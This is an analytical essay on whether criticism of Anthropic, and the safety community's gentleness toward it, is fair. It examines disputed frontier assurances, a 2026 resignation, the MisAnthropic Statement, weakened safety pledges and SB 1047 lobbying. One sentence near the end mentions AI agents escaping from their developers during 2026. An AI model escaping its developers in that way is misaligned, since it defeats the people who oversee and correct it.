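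Anthropic's staff didn't always meet the standard they wanted from critics. Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied that he had a lot of non-public information that supported very different conclusions, and that several of the citations came from people he knew had lied about Anthropic. He may be right, but he didn't say who had lied or about what, so the people he accused couldn't defend themselves and readers couldn't tell which sources to discount. One reader complained that comments like this amount to asking everyone to defer to his judgment. Hatfield-Dodds did agree with some of the underlying facts but objected to how the author had framed them.

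### Whether Anthropic's founders started the race

One central claim in the accelerationist post is that Anthropic's founders sped up AI before founding the company. Its main source is the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Hao describes Dario Amodei insisting that OpenAI train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, when some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. An Anthropic employee replied that, in their experience, Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic, but didn't identify an error in this account.

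Part of the claim doesn't depend on Hao. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote a January 2020 paper on how language models improve with more data, computing power and size. Publishing it showed competitors that scaling was likely to work. The post's estimate of the effect has much weaker support. Its author guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's group had removed most of the obstacles. The evidence is that Google's executives declined to invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT came out. That suggests some acceleration, but nobody can say how long another company would have taken.

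A commenter objected that the word "accelerationist" usually refers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, or who want society to collapse sooner. Neither describes the motives of most people at Anthropic. The author meant that the founders' actions had accelerated AI, and could have said so in the title.

Another of the post's central claims is that the safety community helped launch Anthropic, which then raced. Jaan Tallinn, who had led the company's first large investment round, told the author in a reply that FTX had not taken part in that round and had bought non-voting shares later. The post now corrects this by listing the rounds separately. Tallinn also rejected the idea that Anthropic would have struggled without investors like him. He thought the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, and had mainly wanted to limit the role of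 venture capitalists' profit motive.

Tallinn has an obvious interest in believing that his money did no harm, but he is probably right that prominent AI founders can find investors. He was less sure about recruitment, saying that Anthropic might have found it easier to hire its first staff because it could point to safety-minded backers. He had also hesitated to invest because it would signal approval, and Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, had declined to invest partly for that reason. The claim about money is therefore doubtful, but the claim that respected people lent Anthropic credibility is fairly well supported.

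### The disputed promise not to advance the frontier

Both authors also accuse Anthropic of abandoning an early assurance that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. People who believed there was such an assurance remember different versions of it.

| Who reported it | What they understood | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier | A remark he later took down, which another user had seen |
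| Gwern | Anthropic would train leading models but release only second-best ones | Gwern's own account of talking to Amodei in October 2022 |
| Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive | The same commitment that Moskovitz described | The untrustworthiness post, without a named source |
| A LessWrong commenter | Anthropic intended to stay 18 or 24 months behind | The commenter's memory of an employee, who later denied saying it |

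These accounts partly support one another, since several people came away with a similar idea. But Gwern spoke up after Moskovitz's remark was circulating, and one person's memory can shape another's. The untrustworthiness post also expresses uncertainty about whether Gwern had taken Amodei's words as a commitment. When a LessWrong user asked Anthropic employees about it at a social event, some said it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been a priority for a while.

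Anthropic's recorded statements were more cautious than any of these memories. In its core views on safety, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. That month Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic shouldn't be racing ahead or building much bigger models than other companies. Neither statement promised that Anthropic would never release the most capable model, though a reader could easily have drawn that conclusion.

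In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its peers on most common tests. If the company had been following the policy Gwern described, it evidently no longer was, and the critics found no announcement of a change. The LessWrong user who had questioned the employees listed possible explanations, including listeners reading too much into Amodei's words, a real change of mind, and deliberate deception. The evidence doesn't settle which is right. One commenter, who had once worked at MIRI, thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but said its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting what they would do.

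An unwritten assurance is hard to enforce because there is no agreed wording. Gwern's version allowed Anthropic to train the world's best model as long as it kept the model private, while Moskovitz's apparently didn't. Neither version had an end date or specified what would happen if a rival moved first. If a founder changes course, the founder and the listener can sincerely disagree about whether the assurance was a plan or a promise. The listener may not even learn of the change, because founders don't have to publish revisions to what they said in conversation.

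Someone who hears such an assurance can email the founder the same day to check that they understood it correctly. An investor can also make the investment conditional on it. If the founder refuses to put anything in writing, that is also useful to know before investing. A critic writing now can defensibly say that Amodei left several people with a belief that Anthropic's conduct later contradicted, but the record does not support the stronger claim that Anthropic broke its promise.

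### What Coxon's resignation was about

A lab can also misdescribe a critic's concerns. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Amodei said on television that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic, according to Nate Soares's paraphrase. Coxon publicly disagreed almost immediately.

The resignation posts contain support for each of them. The posts faulted OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) described the researcher's concerns as covering Anthropic and its competitors. But one of the posts that paddo quotes, about the belief that nobody else would act responsibly, is about Anthropic alone and attacks the company's main reason for existing.

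A week after resigning, Coxon gave more detail in a Q&A on X. According to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), which relays a *Business Insider* report, he said that Anthropic's leaders were wrong to justify racing by its expected results. In his view, nobody should join such a race even if it is inevitable. He accused them of largely starting the latest race toward self-improving AI, and said this had forced OpenAI to drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator. He also thought Anthropic's leaders distrusted the Chinese and American governments too much to believe negotiations could succeed.

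Amodei probably spoke before that session, so it would be unfair to blame him for not anticipating it. Going by the resignation posts alone, his remark is defensible if "primarily" means that Coxon criticized more than one company. But most viewers would have taken it to mean that Coxon had no serious complaint about Anthropic, which was false. Nobody could have objected if Amodei had said that Coxon criticized Anthropic and OpenAI equally. Coxon knows best what concerned him, so once he disagreed, the fair response was to quote him.

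Coxon's own statements need checking too. He wrote that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. This was accurate, but he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, and a reader might have assumed he had watched the company for much longer. His claim about Sora is an inference about why a competitor made a decision. He had worked at OpenAI earlier that year and may well have known the reason, but confirming the claim would take evidence from OpenAI.

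### Signs that a criticism is unfair

Criticism that relies on guilt by association tends to name many people and describe few actions. The accelerationist post connects Anthropic to military AI partly through Eric Schmidt, who invested in the company. Schmidt is an old colleague of Jason Matheny, a former Anthropic trustee. Matheny founded a think tank with a grant that came through Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. All of these links could be true even if Anthropic had never done anything for a military. The same part of the post has much better evidence, which is that Anthropic arranged with Palantir and Amazon in November 2024 to provide Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. This is something Anthropic itself did, though people can disagree about whether it was wrong.

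Both sides attacked motives. One commenter on the untrustworthiness post compared Amodei to a hit man and concluded that he had betrayed AI safety for a fortune. Nobody can disprove this charge, because any profitable decision fits it. In the same discussion, a reader who disliked the post wondered whether its author assumed bad faith because he was Russian. The author objected that his ethnic origin had nothing to do with whether his facts were right. To their credit, the reader disclosed in the comment that about two-thirds of their wealth was in OpenAI shares.

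That reader's better complaint was that "untrustworthy" is too vague to help anyone decide what to do. They wanted to know whether Anthropic was less trustworthy than other labs, companies in general, or some stated standard. They also questioned the claim that Anthropic was basically as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Both companies sell products, but they might divide their staff, computing power and executives' time very differently. A charge is probably too vague if the critic can't say what evidence would refute it.

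Comparison with other labs has limits, however. The untrustworthiness post readily says that other companies behaved much worse over SB 1047, but still holds that Anthropic behaved badly. Mowshowitz likewise argues that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires. A critic should therefore say whether a lab is failing by comparison with its rivals or by some absolute standard, because showing that its rivals are worse answers only the first criticism.

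Outdated criticisms are easy to repeat because they were once true. In 2025, the untrustworthiness post said that Anthropic didn't advocate a global pause or slowdown. By September 2026 Amodei was saying "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), though he still opposed a general pause. A critic who repeated the post's claim today would therefore be wrong about the slowdown, though still right about the pause. Similarly, paddo wrote in September that Amodei's agreement with Coxon had "changed nothing", 11 weeks before Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run.

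Praise also goes out of date. Anthropic deserves credit for its costly choice to hold back its first Claude model in 2022, but that choice doesn't show how the company will treat a model it finishes next year. Dating each judgment lets readers see which ones need checking again.

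## Judging whether the community is too gentle with Anthropic

Accurate criticism of a lab can still be part of an unfair pattern if the critics keep quiet when a lab they like does the same thing. People often accuse the AI safety community of favoring Anthropic this way, since most of the company's early staff came from the community. The charge is true only if the community would object sooner or more harshly to the same conduct from OpenAI. Looking only at how harshly the community criticizes Anthropic therefore can't prove or refute it.

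### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, probably the largest joint attack on Anthropic, appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The signers of the three-sentence statement fault Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such AI or that it could leave too much power in too few hands. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". A short preface explains that they name only one lab because, although Anthropic's rivals are racing too, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

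The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks runs, organized the statement. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center's announcement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while pitching it to stock-market investors as a core advantage. It also accused Anthropic of weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

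The third charge, that Anthropic weakens safety bills, implies that it wants too little regulation. The statement instead accuses it of lobbying for "self-serving" regulation, which may mean wanting too much, to shut out competitors. This vaguer wording let people with opposite complaints sign the same text. The signers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wants a ban on developing superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said they disagreed about almost everything but all saw the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The range of signers makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But the statement asks for no particular change, because Anthropic couldn't satisfy both Tegmark and Verdon.

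Other signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Soares, who published his own attack on Anthropic the next day, signed for MIRI. About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). By November 24 there were more than 1,000.

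Some of the people behind the statement had interests of their own. Hendrycks had advised Anthropic's competitor xAI on safety, and the political arm of his Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic wanted to amend. Igor Babuschkin, another signer, co-founded xAI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes free models that compete with Anthropic's. The center also understated its role a little. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described it as having "joined" a coalition, but six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that it had led the statement.

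#### How well the charges hold up

The charge about racing has the best support, because Anthropic accepts much of it. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, cites the company's in-house chip team, its $500 billion in deals for computing power, and Claude now leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Dario Amodei answered that these were ordinary business, and that Anthropic's example influences the industry much more when the company is at the frontier. He and the signers agree that Anthropic is trying to stay at the frontier, but disagree about whether that makes the world safer.

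Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change. The company published the new policy, newspapers covered it, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it publicly. "Quietly" is a much better description of how a commitment disappeared from the October 2024 version. The record on SB 1047 and the leaked draft bill gives some support to the signers' claim about lobbying, but Anthropic also backed SB 53. "Self-serving" is a judgment about motive, which the signers didn't try to prove in their three sentences.

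Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to the statement publicly. The closest it came was after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, when a spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper said set out when to slow development. The policy had dropped its unilateral pause commitments seven months earlier, so the signers had some reason to complain that the company was still using it to bolster its reputation.

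No prominent member of the safety community seems to have published an objection to the statement either. The obvious objection, which people had raised in earlier arguments, is that attacking the most safety-minded lab helps the others.

### The groups that reportedly agreed but did not sign

Hendrycks said some groups privately agreed with the statement but wouldn't sign it because they feared for their relationships or their funding. If he is right, their refusal is direct evidence of self-censorship about Anthropic. But he didn't name the groups or describe any threat, and nobody seems to have publicly confirmed or denied what he said.

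The claim is plausible. The statement came out when Anthropic's staff were about to become some of the field's richest potential donors, so a group had reason to worry about money. A group afraid to sign also couldn't confirm the story without revealing the opinion it wanted to hide. But an organizer whose friends haven't signed has a motive to blame fear, and "I agree, but I can't sign" is a polite way to turn someone down. A group might also have accepted the charge about racing but rejected the phrase about amassing power.

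The names on the website on the first day are consistent with fear. None of the about 90 people listed gave METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research or Coefficient Giving as an affiliation. The safety groups listed included MIRI, ControlAI, PauseAI, Evitable and the Future of Life Institute, which were already campaigning against the labs or calling for a halt. However, hundreds of people signed later, and some from the missing groups may be among them. Evaluators also have a good reason not to sign such a statement even if they aren't afraid. METR could hardly review Anthropic's next risk report as a neutral party after declaring the company unsafe.

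Hendrycks could make the claim much stronger without exposing anyone. He could show the groups' messages to a journalist, who would publish only how many groups there were, what kind of work they did, and whether they were worried about Anthropic, its employees or another funder. A group that fears losing access to Anthropic's models has a different problem from one that fears Coefficient Giving, and different people would have to fix each one.

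### Why people think Anthropic gets off lightly

Anthropic's ties to the community are closer than any other lab's. Many critics have friends on its staff, and METR has disclosed that some of METR's own people do. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, says that much of the extinction-focused part of effective altruism functions in practice as a "talent pipeline for Anthropic". Some people openly recommend the company. One AI safety researcher wrote on a personal website that people who are determined to make AI more capable, and can't be persuaded to do safety work instead, should at least do it at Anthropic, with DeepMind as second choice. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the least bad option can consistently send people there and call it a danger to humanity, but doing both is awkward.

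Bensinger gave a fuller account in an online argument in 2026. He described a culture of "caginess, soft-pedaling, and trying-to-sound-reassuringly-mundane", and he thought various people in and around Open Philanthropy had contributed to it. In his view, they worried about sounding alarmist when the greater danger was that listeners would conclude that someone had the problem under control. He said that milder conversations over the years hadn't produced the reckoning he expected.

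Bensinger thinks Anthropic benefits from being held to a low standard. A company that mentions extinction at all looks admirable next to an ordinary corporation, and candid next to Sam Altman. He would instead expect a company building something it thinks might kill everyone to raise "the loudest possible alarm", and he pointed out that Amodei gave his 25% estimate that things would go "really, really badly" only when an interviewer asked for it. Bensinger wanted people to judge the company by its average statement, weighted by how prominently it displays each one.

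A count of Anthropic's words partly contradicts Bensinger. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* analysis of official statements, social media posts and articles. In 2026, about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic or Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Critics blamed the warnings for helping to cause an American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, so talking about danger may have cost the company money. But the count doesn't distinguish "this could kill us" from "we take risk very seriously", and it gives a remark deep in an essay the same weight as one in a headline. Anthropic clearly talks about risk more than OpenAI does, but Bensinger could still be right that most of the talk is too soothing.

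Bensinger also argues that the community has done this before. He recalls that when people at MIRI privately doubted OpenAI in its early days, others told them it was crucial to support Altman and Elon Musk because Demis Hassabis was untrustworthy. Later, he says, many of the same sort of people preferred Anthropic because Altman was untrustworthy. If he remembers correctly, the community has twice favored a new lab because it distrusted the leader of the previous one. His account rests on private conversations in which he was on the losing side, but Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is consistent with it.

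Bensinger's opponent thought the mildness was sincere, arguing that people around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic have said plainly that they are worried, and that they sound less desperate than MIRI because they are less desperate. The opponent feared that MIRI would use any support it gained for "knifing other safety advocates" while Altman carried on building. Bensinger replied that he hadn't asked anyone to call the situation hopeless, and that a company can believe it has a chance of success and still warn the public properly. He also admitted that the post that started the argument was sloppy, and that he had deliberately summarized his opponents' views in unflattering terms. His account is more useful for describing how Anthropic's defenders look to MIRI than for explaining why they hold their views.

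### Why others think it gets more than its share

People openly criticize Anthropic on the forums, where both of the long indictments from 2025 appeared. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of one of them, which accused a co-founder of "a straightforward lie" about the company's non-disparagement agreements. Nobody seems to have counted the critical posts about each lab, and a raw count would mislead. People write about the company they know, so Anthropic would attract more posts of every kind, including friendly ones.

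Some critics openly single Anthropic out. Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, uses *Anthropic delenda est* to answer people who ask why Anthropic is a target when there are worse companies. Elmore calls it "if not the most evil AI company, the most insidious". In Elmore's view, Anthropic does the same harm as the other labs by building superintelligence, and more harm by popularizing the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic makes it. If that is right, the most respectable lab deserves the most criticism, and a lab could attract more criticism by improving its safety work.

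Mowshowitz is harder to place on either side. He credits Anthropic with bold stands that required large sacrifices, an unusual governance structure, and a relatively strong safety culture, which he still considers inadequate, but writes that at other times the company is "deeply disappointing". In the same discussion, he gives only part of a sentence to OpenAI ceasing to support export controls on AI chips, which Anthropic still backs. He may well have covered that elsewhere, but a reader of that post would learn far more about Anthropic's failings than about OpenAI's retreat on a policy that many safety advocates care about.

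The researcher who recommended Anthropic to capabilities workers now regrets having been "too critical of Anthropic specifically". He used to complain that Amodei put the chance of human extinction at around 25% and was building superintelligence anyway. He now thinks this was a mistake, because Amodei deserves credit for his openness even if his actions don't fit his beliefs. He ranks true beliefs with matching actions first, true beliefs with conflicting actions second, and false beliefs last. Someone punished for the second can escape the punishment by changing their actions, but it is easier to stop believing in the danger.

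That is a good reason not to mock Amodei for admitting the risk, but a critic can praise the admission and still ask for his conduct to match it. The researcher may also have acquired a new bias while correcting an earlier one. He defended his preference by saying that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had no safety team. That was too harsh on OpenAI, where Boaz Barak and others have worked on safety.

### How to test the charge

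Two people who disagree can read all this without changing their minds, because neither side compares similar cases. A fairer test would be to find occasions when two labs did nearly the same thing and compare who objected, how soon, and how strongly.

If Anthropic gets the gentler reaction, one possible explanation is bias, since critics may like the people involved, hope to work with them, or need their money. Another is better information, since a critic with friends at Anthropic may know of a safeguard or a good reason that the public hasn't heard about. A third is that Anthropic did something less bad. This last explanation is the easiest to check and should be checked first. Someone can remove the companies' names from the two documents and ask people outside AI, such as drug safety specialists, which change is worse.

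#### Weakened pledges

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to make sure it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's dangerous abilities.

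Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei has defended this as necessary for flexibility. The two changes are fairly comparable, because each company loosened a promise that would have bound it whatever its rivals did.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Reserved a right to lower its requirements if a rival was careless | Dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop |
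| An early objector | Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI | Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute |
| Public defenders | The company | Karnofsky and, later, Amodei |
| Criticism in July 2026 | Safety index reviewers faulted it along with three other labs | The same |
| Later criticism | No comparable campaign | Calvin's list in October, the MisAnthropic Statement in November |

Adler objected within days that OpenAI had also stopped requiring safety tests of some customized versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes. Khlaaf criticized Anthropic in press coverage of the February revision. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. But her criticism isn't good evidence of how the safety community behaves, because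 she is outside the community and disagrees with its priorities. She has long thought that Anthropic worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

Community members wrote rebuttals to Karnofsky's defense, and Bensinger accused Anthropic of lying to the public about whether the policy had been a binding commitment. That accusation is at least as harsh as anything Adler said about OpenAI. The criticism of Anthropic also lasted longer. Nine months after the revision, it was still one of the three main charges in a statement with more than 1,000 signers, while critics had mostly stopped discussing OpenAI's change.

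The community as a whole wasn't gentler with Anthropic in this pair of cases, probably partly because Anthropic's change was bigger. OpenAI reserved a conditional right that it might never use, whereas Anthropic gave up a commitment that many people regarded as the point of the policy. OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business also gave its critics something bigger to criticize that spring. About a week after the framework changed, a group that included former employees and Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter against the plan.

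The comparison is weaker evidence about organizations that depend on Anthropic or on donors close to it, because the harshest critics, such as Bensinger and Elmore, had little to lose. A stricter test would cover only groups that receive grants from Coefficient Giving or have access to Anthropic's models, and compare what each published about both changes. Silence about Anthropic's change alone would support Hendrycks, whereas silence about both would suggest a habit of staying out of such disputes.

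#### The letters on SB 1047

On August 21, 2024, a week before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, opposing it. He argued that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and companies out of the state, and that the federal government should handle the risks it addressed. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Anthropic had sent a tougher letter in July, asking for most of the amendments that the legislature then made.

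OpenAI got a faster and more personal reaction. Within two days, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left the company over safety, published a letter saying they were disappointed but not surprised by its opposition. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation and now opposed an actual bill. Anthropic's July letter also had critics, including Tegmark, but the fullest attack on its lobbying, the forum post that called the company untrustworthy, didn't come until the following year.

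This looks like gentler treatment, and Anthropic had mostly earned it. OpenAI tried to stop SB 1047, while Anthropic ended up mildly in favor of it, so anyone who wanted the bill to pass had good reason to be angrier with OpenAI, even if they had no personal ties to Anthropic. The two letters are therefore a poor comparison for detecting bias. It would be better to compare the July letter with one from another large lab that had demanded similar amendments and then given the result lukewarm support, but no other large lab did.

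SB 1047's supporters were negotiating with Anthropic and could see which requests were firm, which may also have affected what they said publicly. Some may have kept their complaints private in July because they still hoped for a favorable letter in August, which they more or less got. Their silence would then have been tactical rather than biased, though an outsider couldn't have told the difference at the time.

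Comparing reactions to Anthropic in 2024 and 2026 is more revealing. In 2024, its lobbying drew scattered complaints over many months. When its draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, Calvin was publicly angry within about three hours. Within days, Mowshowitz called the situation "quite bad" and wrote that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he would now find unacceptable even on good terms. In his later post, he said it wasn't clear that the draft was better than passing nothing. If the community was protecting Anthropic in 2024, much of that protection was gone by 2026. But the draft was also easier to criticize than the July letter because critics had its full text, and people were less patient after a summer of AI agents escaping from their developers.

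### Separating bias from better information

Matched events can show that a reaction was gentler than the conduct deserved, but not why. For that, it helps to compare critics who have ties to Anthropic with critics who don't, and to have both groups judge both companies. Suppose each group rates how serious a pair of similar lapses was, on a scale from 0 to 10, with these invented results:

| | OpenAI's lapse | Anthropic's lapse | Difference |
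|---|---|---|---|
| Critics without ties to Anthropic | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Critics with ties to Anthropic | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Both groups think Anthropic's lapse was less serious, and the 1 point they agree on probably reflects a real difference in conduct. The critics with ties are more lenient by another 2 points (3 − 1), which could reflect bias or information. The calculation would also be wrong if the critics without ties had a grudge against Anthropic, perhaps because they worked for OpenAI, so that group shouldn't include anyone with ties to a competitor.

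Hidden information sometimes becomes public, which can help separate the two explanations. If well-connected critics are mild because they know something reassuring, later disclosures should tend to prove them right. The record so far is short and mixed. Anyone who trusted Anthropic in early 2024 not to use secret non-disparagement agreements was mistaken. The private version of the August 2026 risk report gave METR new grounds for criticism, but METR still agreed that the current risk of catastrophe was low, which a hostile outsider would probably have doubted. Critics could help by writing down now what they expect based on their private knowledge, with a date by which others can check.

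An experiment could test the effect of the company's name. Researchers would describe an invented lapse, such as a lab releasing a model two weeks before its safety tests were complete, and tell half the participants that the lab was Anthropic and the other half that it was OpenAI. Participants who forgave Anthropic more readily might still be reasoning sensibly, because they might assume it had a better excuse. A second version would therefore give both labs the same excuse. If participants were still more lenient toward Anthropic, it would be hard to attribute the difference to better information about the company.

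Even a clear gap in criticism between people with and without ties to Anthropic wouldn't prove that the ties caused it. People who admire Anthropic are more likely to apply there, befriend its staff and accept its employees' donations, so the admiration may come first. Following the same people and groups over time would be better. An unusually good opportunity is coming, because most Anthropic employees can't sell or give away much of their stock until spring 2027. After that, some safety groups will receive their money and others won't. Before the money arrives, a researcher would need to record how often and how harshly each group criticizes Anthropic and OpenAI, then do so again a year or two after the donations begin. If the groups that took the money grew milder about Anthropic but not about OpenAI, while the others didn't change, that would be much better evidence than anyone has today.
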